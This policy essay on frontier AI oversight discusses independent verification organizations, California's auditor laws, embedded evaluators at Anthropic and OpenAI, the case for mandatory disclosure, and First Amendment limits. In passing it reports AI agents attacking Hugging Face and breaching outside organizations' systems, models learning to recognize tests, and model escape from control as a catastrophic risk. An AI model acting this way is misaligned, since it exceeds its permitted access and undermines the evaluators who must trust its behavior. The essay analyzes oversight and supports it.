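An IVO would judge whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines these as levels at which a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each.

Suppose a model will bring $20 billion in benefits over a year but might contribute to a disaster that causes $500 billion in damage. The break-even probability is:

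$20 billion ÷ $500 billion = 4%

Two competent independent verification organizations (IVOs) could easily disagree about whether a developer passes, because nobody can estimate the probability of an unprecedented disaster precisely enough to tell 1% from 5%. If the disaster would cause $500 billion in damage, an IVO that puts the chance at 1% expects $5 billion in damage and passes the developer, while one that puts it at 5% expects $25 billion and fails it.

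The definition also allows developers of useful models to skip worthwhile safeguards. If a $100 million safeguard would cut the chance of disaster from 1% to 0.1%, it would prevent $4.5 billion in expected damage. Yet the developer could leave it out because the model's benefits already outweigh the risk. A better rule would also require any safeguard that costs little compared with the harm it prevents.

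#### Reports and referrals

The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't soften it first. If a developer received a report on March 1 that recommended changes, it would have until March 15 to tell the IVO what it planned to do. The IVO would then have a week to judge whether the plan was adequate. By March 31, the developer would have to send its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary, and publish a redacted copy of the original report.

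The six-month schedule is a minimum. If new information showed that an earlier favorable finding no longer held, the IVO would have seven days to send a supplemental report. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident. These rules would also apply to models a company uses only in-house.

If an IVO determined that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter within 72 hours to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. For anything less urgent, the bill doesn't expressly require a developer to follow the IVO's recommendations, but the developer must describe its plans. The Under Secretary's regulations could make corrective action mandatory in some cases.

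#### Winning and losing a license

To get a license, an applicant would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its benchmarks, methods and staff. The Under Secretary would have to find every part of the plan adequate. An IVO could hire specialists, such as virologists, but would remain responsible for their work.

The Under Secretary would have to revoke the license of an IVO that lost its independence, departed seriously from its plan or relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete. An IVO would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it showed that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out.

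That exception encourages IVOs to report problems, as intended. But it could also encourage them to protect themselves by recommending every conceivable fix, and the important recommendations might get lost.

Losing a license would be the main threat to a careless IVO, because the bill shields licensed IVOs from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, few organizations would risk assessing a model that might contribute to billions of dollars in damage. But full immunity for negligence goes further than necessary, because a cap on damages would limit that risk and still give IVOs a financial reason to be careful.

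### California's rules for auditors

On September 9, 2026, Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, but neither requires a frontier developer to have an audit.

SB 813 also uses the term "independent verification organization" (IVO), but a California IVO has a much weaker role than a federal one would. Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), by January 1, 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for designating IVOs, covering expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

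A designated independent verification organization (IVO) will report every year to the agency and the Legislature on its methods, funding and governance, but it doesn't have to report what it found at any company. The law expressly allows developers not to hire an IVO.

A developer might still hire an outside auditor because of the law's clause on lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence, though not conclusive. The clause therefore gives careful companies a modest legal benefit without making audited companies immune from liability.

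The final version of California's SB 813 is less ambitious than earlier ones. The January 2026 version would have created a new AI Standards and Safety Commission, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), which lists the nonprofit Fathom as the bill's source. A later version would have counted assessments against an "advanced safety standard" as covered audits, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813*. Under the enacted text, a covered audit examines only the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Sen. McNerney's office's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* still describes the law as the first of its kind in the country.

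Starting January 1, 2029, AB 1405 bars anyone from selling or conducting a covered audit without joining a public state registry. An audit of whether a developer follows its SB 53 framework should count as a covered audit, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow its framework. A laboratory that only tests what a model can do probably won't need to register.

The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) has stricter independence rules than Illinois's law. An auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and it may not audit its own work. It also may not assign someone to audit a subject that the person worked on for the same company in the previous 12 months. Its report must describe what it could not examine, which Illinois's law does not require.

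Earlier drafts would also have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version forbids them to seek or accept one only during the audit. This is a serious weakness, because AI companies can pay far more than most evaluators can, and auditors who hope to be hired afterward have a reason to be lenient.

Accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from many of these requirements. Those rules set strict standards for independence but don't cover how to judge a model's safeguards.

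### Embedded evaluators

While legislators debated annual audits, the two leading developers promised outside evaluators access that would be closer to permanent. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting independent evaluators with access similar to its employees'. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match the commitment. The White House accord later that month included a less specific promise to use an outside auditor.

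In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behavior, explains the appeal of placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. Outsiders have usually tested a nearly finished model shortly before release. By then, the company may have used the model in-house for months, and the model may have learned to recognize tests. Many risks also depend on the company's monitoring and procedures, which a tester can't see from outside. Apollo points out that the Hugging Face attack happened much earlier in development than the usual tests.

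Apollo wants to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion. But its point about timing is correct, since the attack involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

#### Anthropic

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Then, on October 15, 2026, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specializes in biological risks.

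Elbadil's *أنثروبيك تمنح باحثي METR صلاحيات موظفين لتقييم نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي* describes three levels of access that Anthropic gives outside evaluators. METR, the only evaluator at the top level, has company laptops, office space and internal tools. It can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask it to remove certain information, such as sensitive customer data, but METR can tell readers when this happens. Evaluators at the middle level see less but can also publish without approval. At the lowest level, organizations such as SecureBio do narrower reviews and need approval to publish.

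METR's terms are better in some ways than those of a legally required audit. METR will publish its own conclusions, while in Illinois the developer will publish the auditor's report and decide on the redactions. However, Anthropic can change or end its arrangement with METR, whereas an Illinois developer can't opt out of its audit.

#### OpenAI

In October, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were really fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a repost of a CNBC report. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed his account and said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors.

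OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators on November 16, including Apollo, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't provide employee-level access. OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. It called this a first phase, so it could still expand the access, but by late November it had not fulfilled the pledge.

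### Objections to outside audits

#### Developers choose and pay their auditors

An auditor that depends on a company for future work has a reason to please it. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the result doesn't remove this incentive, because the developer can hire someone else next year. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would also choose their own independent verification organizations (IVOs).

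Outside evaluators can have other financial ties to the developers they assess. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for Accenture's evaluation work and that the two companies already run a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the company it assesses. Financial auditing has faced a similar problem. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron and $27 million for other work for the company, which collapsed the following year in an accounting scandal. Congress later banned auditors of public companies from selling most kinds of consulting to their audit clients.

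Evidence from pollution audits suggests that a professional firm's concern for its reputation, the usual defense of letting developers pay their auditors, isn't enough to keep audits honest. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. Those auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was really higher. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less.

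The researchers changed several things at once, and smokestack emissions are easier to recheck than a judgment about catastrophic risk. But legislators could copy much of the design. Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of administering its law, and the FRONTIER Act would charge them registration fees. A similar levy could pay auditors assigned by an official.

#### There are too few qualified auditors

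Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs uses the same comparison against the company in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He argues that banks get whole teams, rotating staff and decades of established practice, while METR has six people at Anthropic, who could spend most of their time just reading the company's internal documents. Bank examiners also have legal powers, while METR is there by invitation.

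Krell is right that six people can't examine everything, though they could investigate a few serious questions well. The shortage is also a reason to start with the few largest companies, as the FRONTIER Act would do with IVOs. The bill would delay the assessments until an IVO had capacity, and the Government Accountability Office would report on the market every year. But the bill sets no limit on the delay, so if nobody qualified for a license, the largest developers would never need an adequacy assessment.

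#### The standards are weak

Illinois requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but accountants developed such standards for financial statements, and frontier AI has no equivalent. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. Two firms could therefore audit the same developer very differently and both claim to have followed best practice.

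Supporters can reply that standards develop through use, and that California's working groups could produce some before the first Illinois audits. This is a good argument for starting with compliance audits, which need less agreement about what is safe, but a weaker one for adequacy assessments, because an IVO with lax methods could give a dangerous model an official-looking approval. The Under Secretary's minimum requirements for assessments would matter more than almost anything in the bill.

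#### Auditors could expose secrets

An auditor may see unreleased research, security weaknesses and test results that would help someone build a weapon. Each outsider with access is another person a spy could target. In Illinois, developers may require auditors to work on company premises and may restrict their note-taking and copying. The FRONTIER Act has the same rule for compliance audits, but restrictions on an independent verification organization (IVO) would have to be reasonable and narrowly tailored to protect confidential business information.

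Precautions that restrict auditors can weaken an audit. An auditor who can't take notes, for example, will struggle to compare this year's records with last year's. A good compromise is to allow the restrictions but make the auditor disclose any that limited its work, as the FRONTIER Act would require of IVOs.

Anthropic argues that because it can't safely publish everything, outsiders should see the sensitive evidence and publish their conclusions. This argument is persuasive only if employees can speak freely to those outsiders. Illinois law protects certain employees who report dangers to officials or managers, but it doesn't list the company's outside auditor among the recipients it covers. An engineer who volunteers a damaging fact during an audit could therefore have less legal protection than one who takes it to the state attorney general.

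## The arguments over making disclosure mandatory

The case for compelling developers to disclose what their models can do has five premises:

1. People outside the companies need information about capabilities to make decisions.
2. Developers hold that information and have reasons to withhold it.
3. Voluntary disclosure doesn't close the gap.
4. The people who receive the information can act on it.
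5. The benefits exceed the costs.

California's first frontier AI bill, SB 1047, relied on liability and shutdown duties. Disclosure became the main alternative only after that bill failed.

### SB 1047 and the turn to transparency

SB 1047 would have required safety tests for models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024). Developers would also have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models they directly controlled caused harm or imminent threats to public safety, according to *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (Los Angeles Times, 2024). They would have had to be able to turn those models off. The bill would also have barred the release of any covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or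 comparable harm.

Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two pioneers of modern AI, signed a letter calling the bill "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Many of the bill's opponents, including Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had ties to AI companies. The essay *AI policy should prioritize visibility into trajectories* quotes the letter but says financial interests alone probably don't explain which side people took.

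In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He said this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill imposed strict standards on even a large model's most basic functions, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. But he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and that a California-only law might be justified if it rested on evidence.

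These objections don't fully explain why Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, since it also covers only models above a computing threshold and puts most of its duties on large companies. The main change from SB 1047 was in the duties. A badly drawn threshold does less damage in a disclosure law, because a company that the law covers by mistake only has to publish documents about a harmless model. Under SB 1047, that company would have needed a shutdown system and faced possible lawsuits.

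To decide whether a risk was unreasonable under a liability law, a court would also have needed some idea of how likely a model was to cause a disaster and what a careful developer would have done about it. Nobody had those answers, but a disclosure law can work without them, and its reports may help courts and legislators find them later. Politics probably mattered too. Analysts at the California State Assembly described SB 53 as "very light-touch", and a lighter bill was easier for the governor who had vetoed SB 1047 to sign.

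Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had disagreed about SB 1047. They nevertheless wrote a joint proposal, the Foundation for American Innovation's *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), which Time first published 16 days after the veto. Both were deeply uncertain whether the next decade of AI would matter about as much as word processing or bring something like a new species. They favored transparency partly because it would do less harm than other rules if they turned out to be wrong. The state laws adopted only some of what they proposed:

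| Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal | What the state laws require |
|---|---|
| Tell the public when a developer first observes a major new capability, even in an unreleased model | No public notice; large developers send officials confidential summaries of risks from internal use |
| Publish the goals and principles that the developer trains the model to follow | Nothing comparable |
| Publish the developer's argument for why its models won't cause a catastrophe | Summaries of risk assessments, at release |
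| Protect whistleblowers, starting from the terms of SB 1047 | Narrower protection in California and Illinois, and none in New York's RAISE Act |

The first item would have revealed the most about capabilities, and none of the three states adopted it.

### Who needs to know

Ball and Kokotajlo defend the first premise on democratic grounds. The leading companies say that AI policy should be set democratically, but voters and legislators can't deliberate about systems they know nothing about. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), the governor's working group gives more practical reasons. It says governments need information about AI models to buy AI products sensibly, write better rules and decide where to spend limited enforcement money. The report does not endorse any particular bill.

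Newsom objected to this premise in his veto message, arguing that danger depends on how people use a system. For example, a hospital choosing software to read X-rays needs to know how accurate it is, and a score for virus design won't help. He is right about most everyday harms. But an attacker can use a general-purpose model from anywhere, so for catastrophic risks, officials need to know what the model itself can do.

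Outsiders could also test each model after its release, but they would usually be testing a version with safeguards, and they would learn nothing about models the company doesn't release.

The working group's experience supports the premise. In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that evidence of weapons risks and loss of control had grown since their draft that March. Much of this evidence came from the companies. In April, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Without such disclosures, the state's advisers would have had an outdated picture of the risk. But the example fits poorly with the third premise, because both companies published this information voluntarily.

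### What developers know and why they might withhold it

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers have significant access to safety-critical information, and that policymakers could write better-targeted rules if developers reported it. Bommasani and colleagues agree that developers know the most about their own models, but warn that they can't fully understand the risks of such a new technology alone. A disclosure law can only make developers report what they have found out, so the working group also wanted outside testing.

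The working group used two historical cases to show that companies may hide such knowledge. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they emphasized doubt. They lobbied for a one-line warning on cigarette packs, which became the first federal rule in 1966. A 1998 settlement with 52 states and territories required them to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. ExxonMobil's researchers projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain.

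These cases show that companies sometimes conceal dangers, but, as Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge, they don't show that AI companies will. The tobacco case is also an imperfect argument for disclosure, because independent researchers had published strong evidence linking smoking to lung cancer by the 1950s, and much of the harm came from the companies' campaign to cast doubt on it.

AI executives also differ in that they discuss catastrophe openly. The Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. But a general warning does a company little harm and may even advertise how powerful its products are. Admitting that a model already on sale helps amateurs with a particular pathogen could bring lawsuits and pressure to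 withdraw it. Companies therefore have more reason to withhold the specific findings that officials need.

Developers have some good reasons to withhold information. A detailed report could help attackers, and rivals could use it to decide which research to copy. Bommasani and colleagues reply that developers can describe risks in general terms, warn those who can fix a specific flaw before publishing it, and send commercially sensitive details only to the government. They also see little harm in publishing what a company's competitors already know. In their view, the industry is so opaque that it could disclose much more before it had to sacrifice any security or trade secrets.

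This reply is weakest for new capabilities, which rivals don't yet know about. Ball and Kokotajlo would have a developer disclose only that its model had gained a capability, without explaining how. Even that can help rivals, because knowing that an approach works saves them from pursuing others. OpenAI released its first model trained to reason at length in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a comparable one the following January, though nobody outside DeepSeek can say how much OpenAI's example helped. Ball and Kokotajlo suggest that a federal office could make the announcement without naming the developer, but there are so few frontier developers that rivals might guess which one it was.

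### Why competition may not be enough

An opponent of new rules could argue that buyers already penalize companies that don't disclose. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each showed how this can happen. Suppose ten companies sell products rated 1 through 10 in quality, and buyers can't tell them apart. Buyers will pay for average quality, which is 5.5, so the company with the best product gains by proving its score. The average among the silent companies is now 5, so the company with a 9 gains by disclosing too. This continues until only the company with the worst product stays silent, and buyers can infer its score.

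The result holds only if disclosure is cheap and verifiable, and buyers understand the information and care about it. Buyers often have little reason to care about dangerous capabilities. A programmer who pays for a coding assistant isn't the one harmed when a stranger uses the same model to make a pathogen, so won't pay extra for a developer that reports on this risk. This may be why almost every company in Stanford's 2025 transparency index published capability scores, while few published the results of pre-release risk tests.

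Even good voluntary disclosure may not last. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) called for a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and system cards, partly to stop them from withdrawing these disclosures as their models became more powerful. That December, Anthropic welcomed SB 53 because it would ensure that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later".

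SB 53 did not stop Anthropic from dropping, two months later, its promise to pause development. This was because Anthropic had made the promise in its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and complies with the law through a separate framework. Any developer can keep its strongest promises out of the document that legally binds it. The law sets a minimum for disclosure, but developers can withdraw anything beyond that minimum as easily as before.

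### Whether anyone can use the information

Bommasani and colleagues favor disclosure to the public because citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology. Anthropic argued in its 2025 proposal that published frameworks and system cards would help policymakers decide whether they needed stricter rules.

Officials may lack the staff or skill to use the disclosures they receive. Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025) reports that the working group listed government resources among the likely difficulties of incident reporting. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that states rely on federal AI institutions for standardized tests. That would help, but CAISI has only a few partners and rarely publishes its findings on American models.

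Expert readers face a different problem. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that outside evaluators such as METR must justify in advance each piece of information they want to publish. Its author, who had just run a months-long effort to inform the public about the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, argues that complete openness about research would make rules much easier to write and enforce. Companies are unlikely to accept that, but the complaint shows that even experts can't do much with a selective summary.

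#### Evidence from other disclosure laws

The working group cites seat belts, building codes and pesticide rules as successes. These examples mostly show that rules about a product's design or use can work, not that publishing information works. Studies of disclosure laws in other industries provide better evidence.

One of the best-known disclosure laws created the Toxics Release Inventory. After a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the U.S. Congress required factories to report how much of each listed chemical they released, but did not limit the releases. James Hamilton found in *Pollution as News* (1995) that the companies in his study lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the first figures came out. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell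 most went on to cut their emissions more than others in their industries. Reported releases fell by nearly half between 1988 and 1999.

Some of this decline may not have been real. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts could have come from factories that fell below the reporting threshold and no longer had to file. Scott de Marchi and Hamilton found in 2006 that government air monitors did not always show the large reductions that factories reported. Both problems could affect AI laws, which also rely on thresholds and on companies' own reports.

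Other studies show that how companies deliver information matters. Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied a rule that made larger water utilities mail annual quality reports to their customers. They estimated that the rule reduced those utilities' violations in Massachusetts by 30% to 44%. Hans Christensen and colleagues (2017) studied a law that made publicly traded mine owners include their safety records in financial reports. The records were already public, but including them in reports to investors reduced injuries by about 13%. By contrast, SB 53 leaves each developer's reports on its own website, and California has no register of the companies the law covers.

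Disclosure can also fail or backfire. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that hospital admissions for foodborne illness in Los Angeles fell by 20% after restaurants had to post hygiene grades. In 2019, Daniel Ho, later a senior adviser to California's working group, and two co-authors showed that the evidence did not support crediting the grades. A large salmonella outbreak had raised the earlier figures across Southern California, so illness also fell in counties that had not changed their grading. David Dranove and colleagues found in 2003 that after New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery, surgeons and hospitals avoided sicker patients, whose health suffered. An AI developer could similarly protect its record by avoiding the tests most likely to produce alarming results.

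In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil conclude that disclosure works when people can use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice and respond to those decisions. Frontier AI reports do poorly by this standard because each developer chooses its own tests, whereas factories report pounds of a named chemical. Investors, insurers and large customers could put pressure on developers, but they would need comparable figures.

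The goal is also different, because most customers want more capable models, whereas nobody wants a factory to release more benzene. An AI disclosure law could therefore succeed while capabilities kept rising, as long as developers improved their safeguards or potential victims prepared better. After testing GPT-6.2 Astra, the British government issued a warning to take old computer systems offline. This shows that officials can act on information about a capability, but they got that information from their own test. The fourth premise is therefore plausible for standardized results that reach people with the power to act, but weak for the loose summaries that state laws now require.

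### What compulsion costs

Bommasani and colleagues argue that disclosure is fairly cheap because companies already produce much of the information for their own use. A rough calculation shows how little it would need to achieve. If ten large developers each spent $2 million a year on compliance, the total cost would be $20 million. The annual chance of a catastrophe would have to fall by the following amount to justify that cost:

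break-even reduction = annual cost ÷ damage from the catastrophe

To justify its cost, mandatory disclosure would have to lower the probability of a disaster that causes $1 billion in damage by 2 percentage points. For a disaster that causes $100 billion, a reduction of 0.02 points would be enough, which makes disclosure look worthwhile. But nobody has measured how much reports reduce the risk, and they don't reduce it at all if recipients can't use them. The calculation also leaves out any harm from revealing secrets.

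#### Smaller companies

In August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to go beyond SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing and to strengthen their cybersecurity. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI company AI Squared, warned that such rules could create a "moat" around established companies if they eventually applied to smaller ones, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI itself had told Newsom a year earlier that large companies could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

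Kimura's concern is reasonable for monitoring, which takes engineers and computing power, but much weaker for disclosure. Under the state laws, a developer with less than $500 million in revenue publishes only a basic report, and most start-ups never train a frontier model. Anthropic's 2025 proposal suggested a much lower cutoff, around $100 million, which would have been stricter on mid-sized companies.

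#### Incumbents writing the rules

Large companies can also shape rules to suit themselves. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025. By September 2026, OpenAI's Chris Lehane was listing it among the laws the company had supported. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national rules on "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. He argued that public standards would reduce the concentration of power, because the frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules.

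So far, the greater danger has been rules that require too little of the incumbents. CSIS found that the state measures that became law resembled existing industry practice. Anthropic openly modeled its 2025 proposal on policies that it, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft already had. Such a law won't keep out competitors, but it may change little at the companies that helped shape it.

A company's proposed disclosure rules can be tested against its own failures. In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposed that developers report a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. That rule probably would not have covered its own models' breaches of outside organizations that year. OpenAI does better on this test. Lehane wants developers to notify any organization whose security their models bypass during development or testing, if the models also gain access to protected systems or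 data. That rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI proposed it only after the attack, but it is a good rule whatever the company's motives.

#### Competition with China

In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) argued mainly against a patchwork of state laws, saying the Space Race would have been harder to win if state rules had held back California's aerospace and technology industries. The same worry applies to any rule that slows American companies. The Associated Press reports that President Trump has also resisted anything that could hinder an industry he considers vital to global competition.

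The competitiveness objection is much stronger against laws that require monitoring or approval before release, which could slow companies considerably, than against laws that require reports. Publishing a summary of finished tests takes little time compared with training a model. Keeping models under control can take much longer than reporting on them. OpenAI said its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, but SB 53 did not require those safeguards.

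Chinese developers can also read American reports without offering anything similar in return. This is a real drawback, though they can already read the system cards that American companies publish by choice, and the laws allow redactions for national security. Supporters add that safety helps American companies compete, though none of those cited here has measured this benefit. Bommasani and colleagues warn that a serious failure could damage the credibility of American AI abroad, and Lehane now argues that people won't adopt technology they don't trust. The FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, likewise says the bill would keep the United States the global leader in AI, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

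### Disclosure without the power to stop a release

Other critics think that disclosure laws do too little. A developer could honestly report that its new model gives amateurs substantial help with a deadly virus, release the model the same day, and still comply with all three state disclosure laws if its framework allowed the release. A company embarrassed by its factory's emissions can cut them the following year, but nobody can undo a pandemic or recall weights that people have already downloaded.

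By June 2026, Anthropic had moved toward this view, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that "transparency alone is no longer sufficient" and that governments should have legal authority to block dangerous deployments. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* also calls for a clearly defined procedure to restrict or pause a model, along with public evaluation results.

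OpenAI was more cautious that month. Its paper *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework based on the state laws, with a stronger CAISI. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, Fatima Faisal Khan points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment. In September, Lehane called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but did not say who would enforce them.

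The main argument against a power to block is that officials could misuse it. The Commerce Department's sudden restriction of two Anthropic models in June 2026 shows how disruptive such a power can be. Anthropic's framework, published the same month, includes several possible limits. One would let an agency act only if required documents were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had too little access, or if the developer's or evaluator's assessment had found a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could not act on its own view of the risk. Another limit would require the agency to go to court.

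Anthropic's later draft bill adopts the court requirement. According to Baker Botts, only the Commerce Department could seek to stop a model, by asking a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and all other federal agencies would lose any power to suspend one. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of harm on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. The bill would therefore protect Anthropic from some government actions while exposing it to new ones.

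This approach returns to the question SB 1047 raised in 2024 of when a model is too dangerous to release. A judge would now have more evidence, because developers and outside evaluators have published far more test results since then. But using those results to block releases would give developers more reason to test gently, describe alarming results vaguely or look for a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's framework suggests randomly assigning highly rated evaluators in the most serious cases, which would address the last problem. The other two would require officials or auditors who can run their own tests, so a power to block releases would make independent testing more important.

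Congress may soon have to choose among these designs. The Associated Press reports that some skeptical Republicans might join the new Democratic majorities in regulating AI, though Trump could veto whatever they pass.

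## Free speech and trade secret limits on compelled disclosure

Two parts of the U.S. Constitution limit what these laws can make developers disclose. The First Amendment protects companies from some government demands to speak, a protection that President Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws also invokes. The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes, which can include trade secrets.

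### Why a duty to publish can violate the First Amendment

Freedom of speech includes the freedom not to speak, for companies as well as individuals. A law that makes a company deliver a particular message changes what the company says, so courts usually strike it down unless the government has a very strong reason for it. They are more lenient toward laws that regulate commercial speech, which in its simplest form is an offer to sell something.

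The Ninth Circuit's *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a ruling by the federal appeals court that covers California, distinguishes three tests:

| Test | When it applies | What the government must show |
|---|---|---|
| *Zauderer* | Compelled commercial speech that is purely factual and uncontroversial | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and burdens speech no more than necessary |
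| Strict scrutiny | Compelled speech that isn't commercial | The interest is compelling, and no less restrictive law would serve it |

The *Zauderer* test comes from a 1985 Supreme Court case about an Ohio lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost. The Court held that the state could require his ads to say that clients might still owe court costs.

Judges decide whether speech is commercial by asking if it is an advertisement, if it refers to a particular product and if the speaker has an economic motive. Mandatory reports are hard to classify because companies write them to obey the law, not to sell anything. Much of the litigation is therefore about which First Amendment test applies.

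### How the Ninth Circuit has treated other disclosure laws

*X Corp.* concerned AB 587, a California law that required large social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and four other kinds of content. California argued that it was asking only about existing policies. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports would still reveal a company's opinions on politically fraught subjects, so strict scrutiny applied. The court suggested that consumers could learn enough if companies disclosed whether they moderated a category, without defining it. It ordered a preliminary injunction, which blocks enforcement while a lawsuit continues, but did not decide whether California could make companies disclose the text of their terms of service.

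Weeks earlier, in *NetChoice v. Bonta*, the same court had ruled against a California law that required online businesses to report on the risks their data practices posed to children. Commentary from AEI, a Washington think tank, describes the concern as children's exposure to "harmful" but lawful speech. California had argued that the First Amendment did not apply to confidential reports to the government. The court disagreed and applied strict scrutiny, because the law made businesses give subjective opinions about harm.

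That account of *NetChoice* comes from the Ninth Circuit's *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), which upheld an Oregon law on drug prices. After a large price increase, drug makers must report their prices, revenue and profits to a state agency and explain the increase. The court treated these disclosures as commercial speech because they concerned specific products on the market, and it held that the law passed intermediate scrutiny. Judge Carlos Bea dissented in part, arguing that the state could not compel companies to explain their pricing strategies. PhRMA (2026), the industry group that lost, asked the Supreme Court to review the decision.

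The closest comparison for AI is *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, which the court decided on November 9, 2026. It concerned two California climate laws, one of them by Scott Wiener, the author of SB 53, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) describes how the judges treated each duty:

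| What companies had to report | Test | Likely constitutional? |
|---|---|---|
| Emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy | Intermediate scrutiny | Yes |
| Emissions from suppliers, customers and other third parties | Strict scrutiny | No |
| Financial risks they face from climate change | Strict scrutiny | No |

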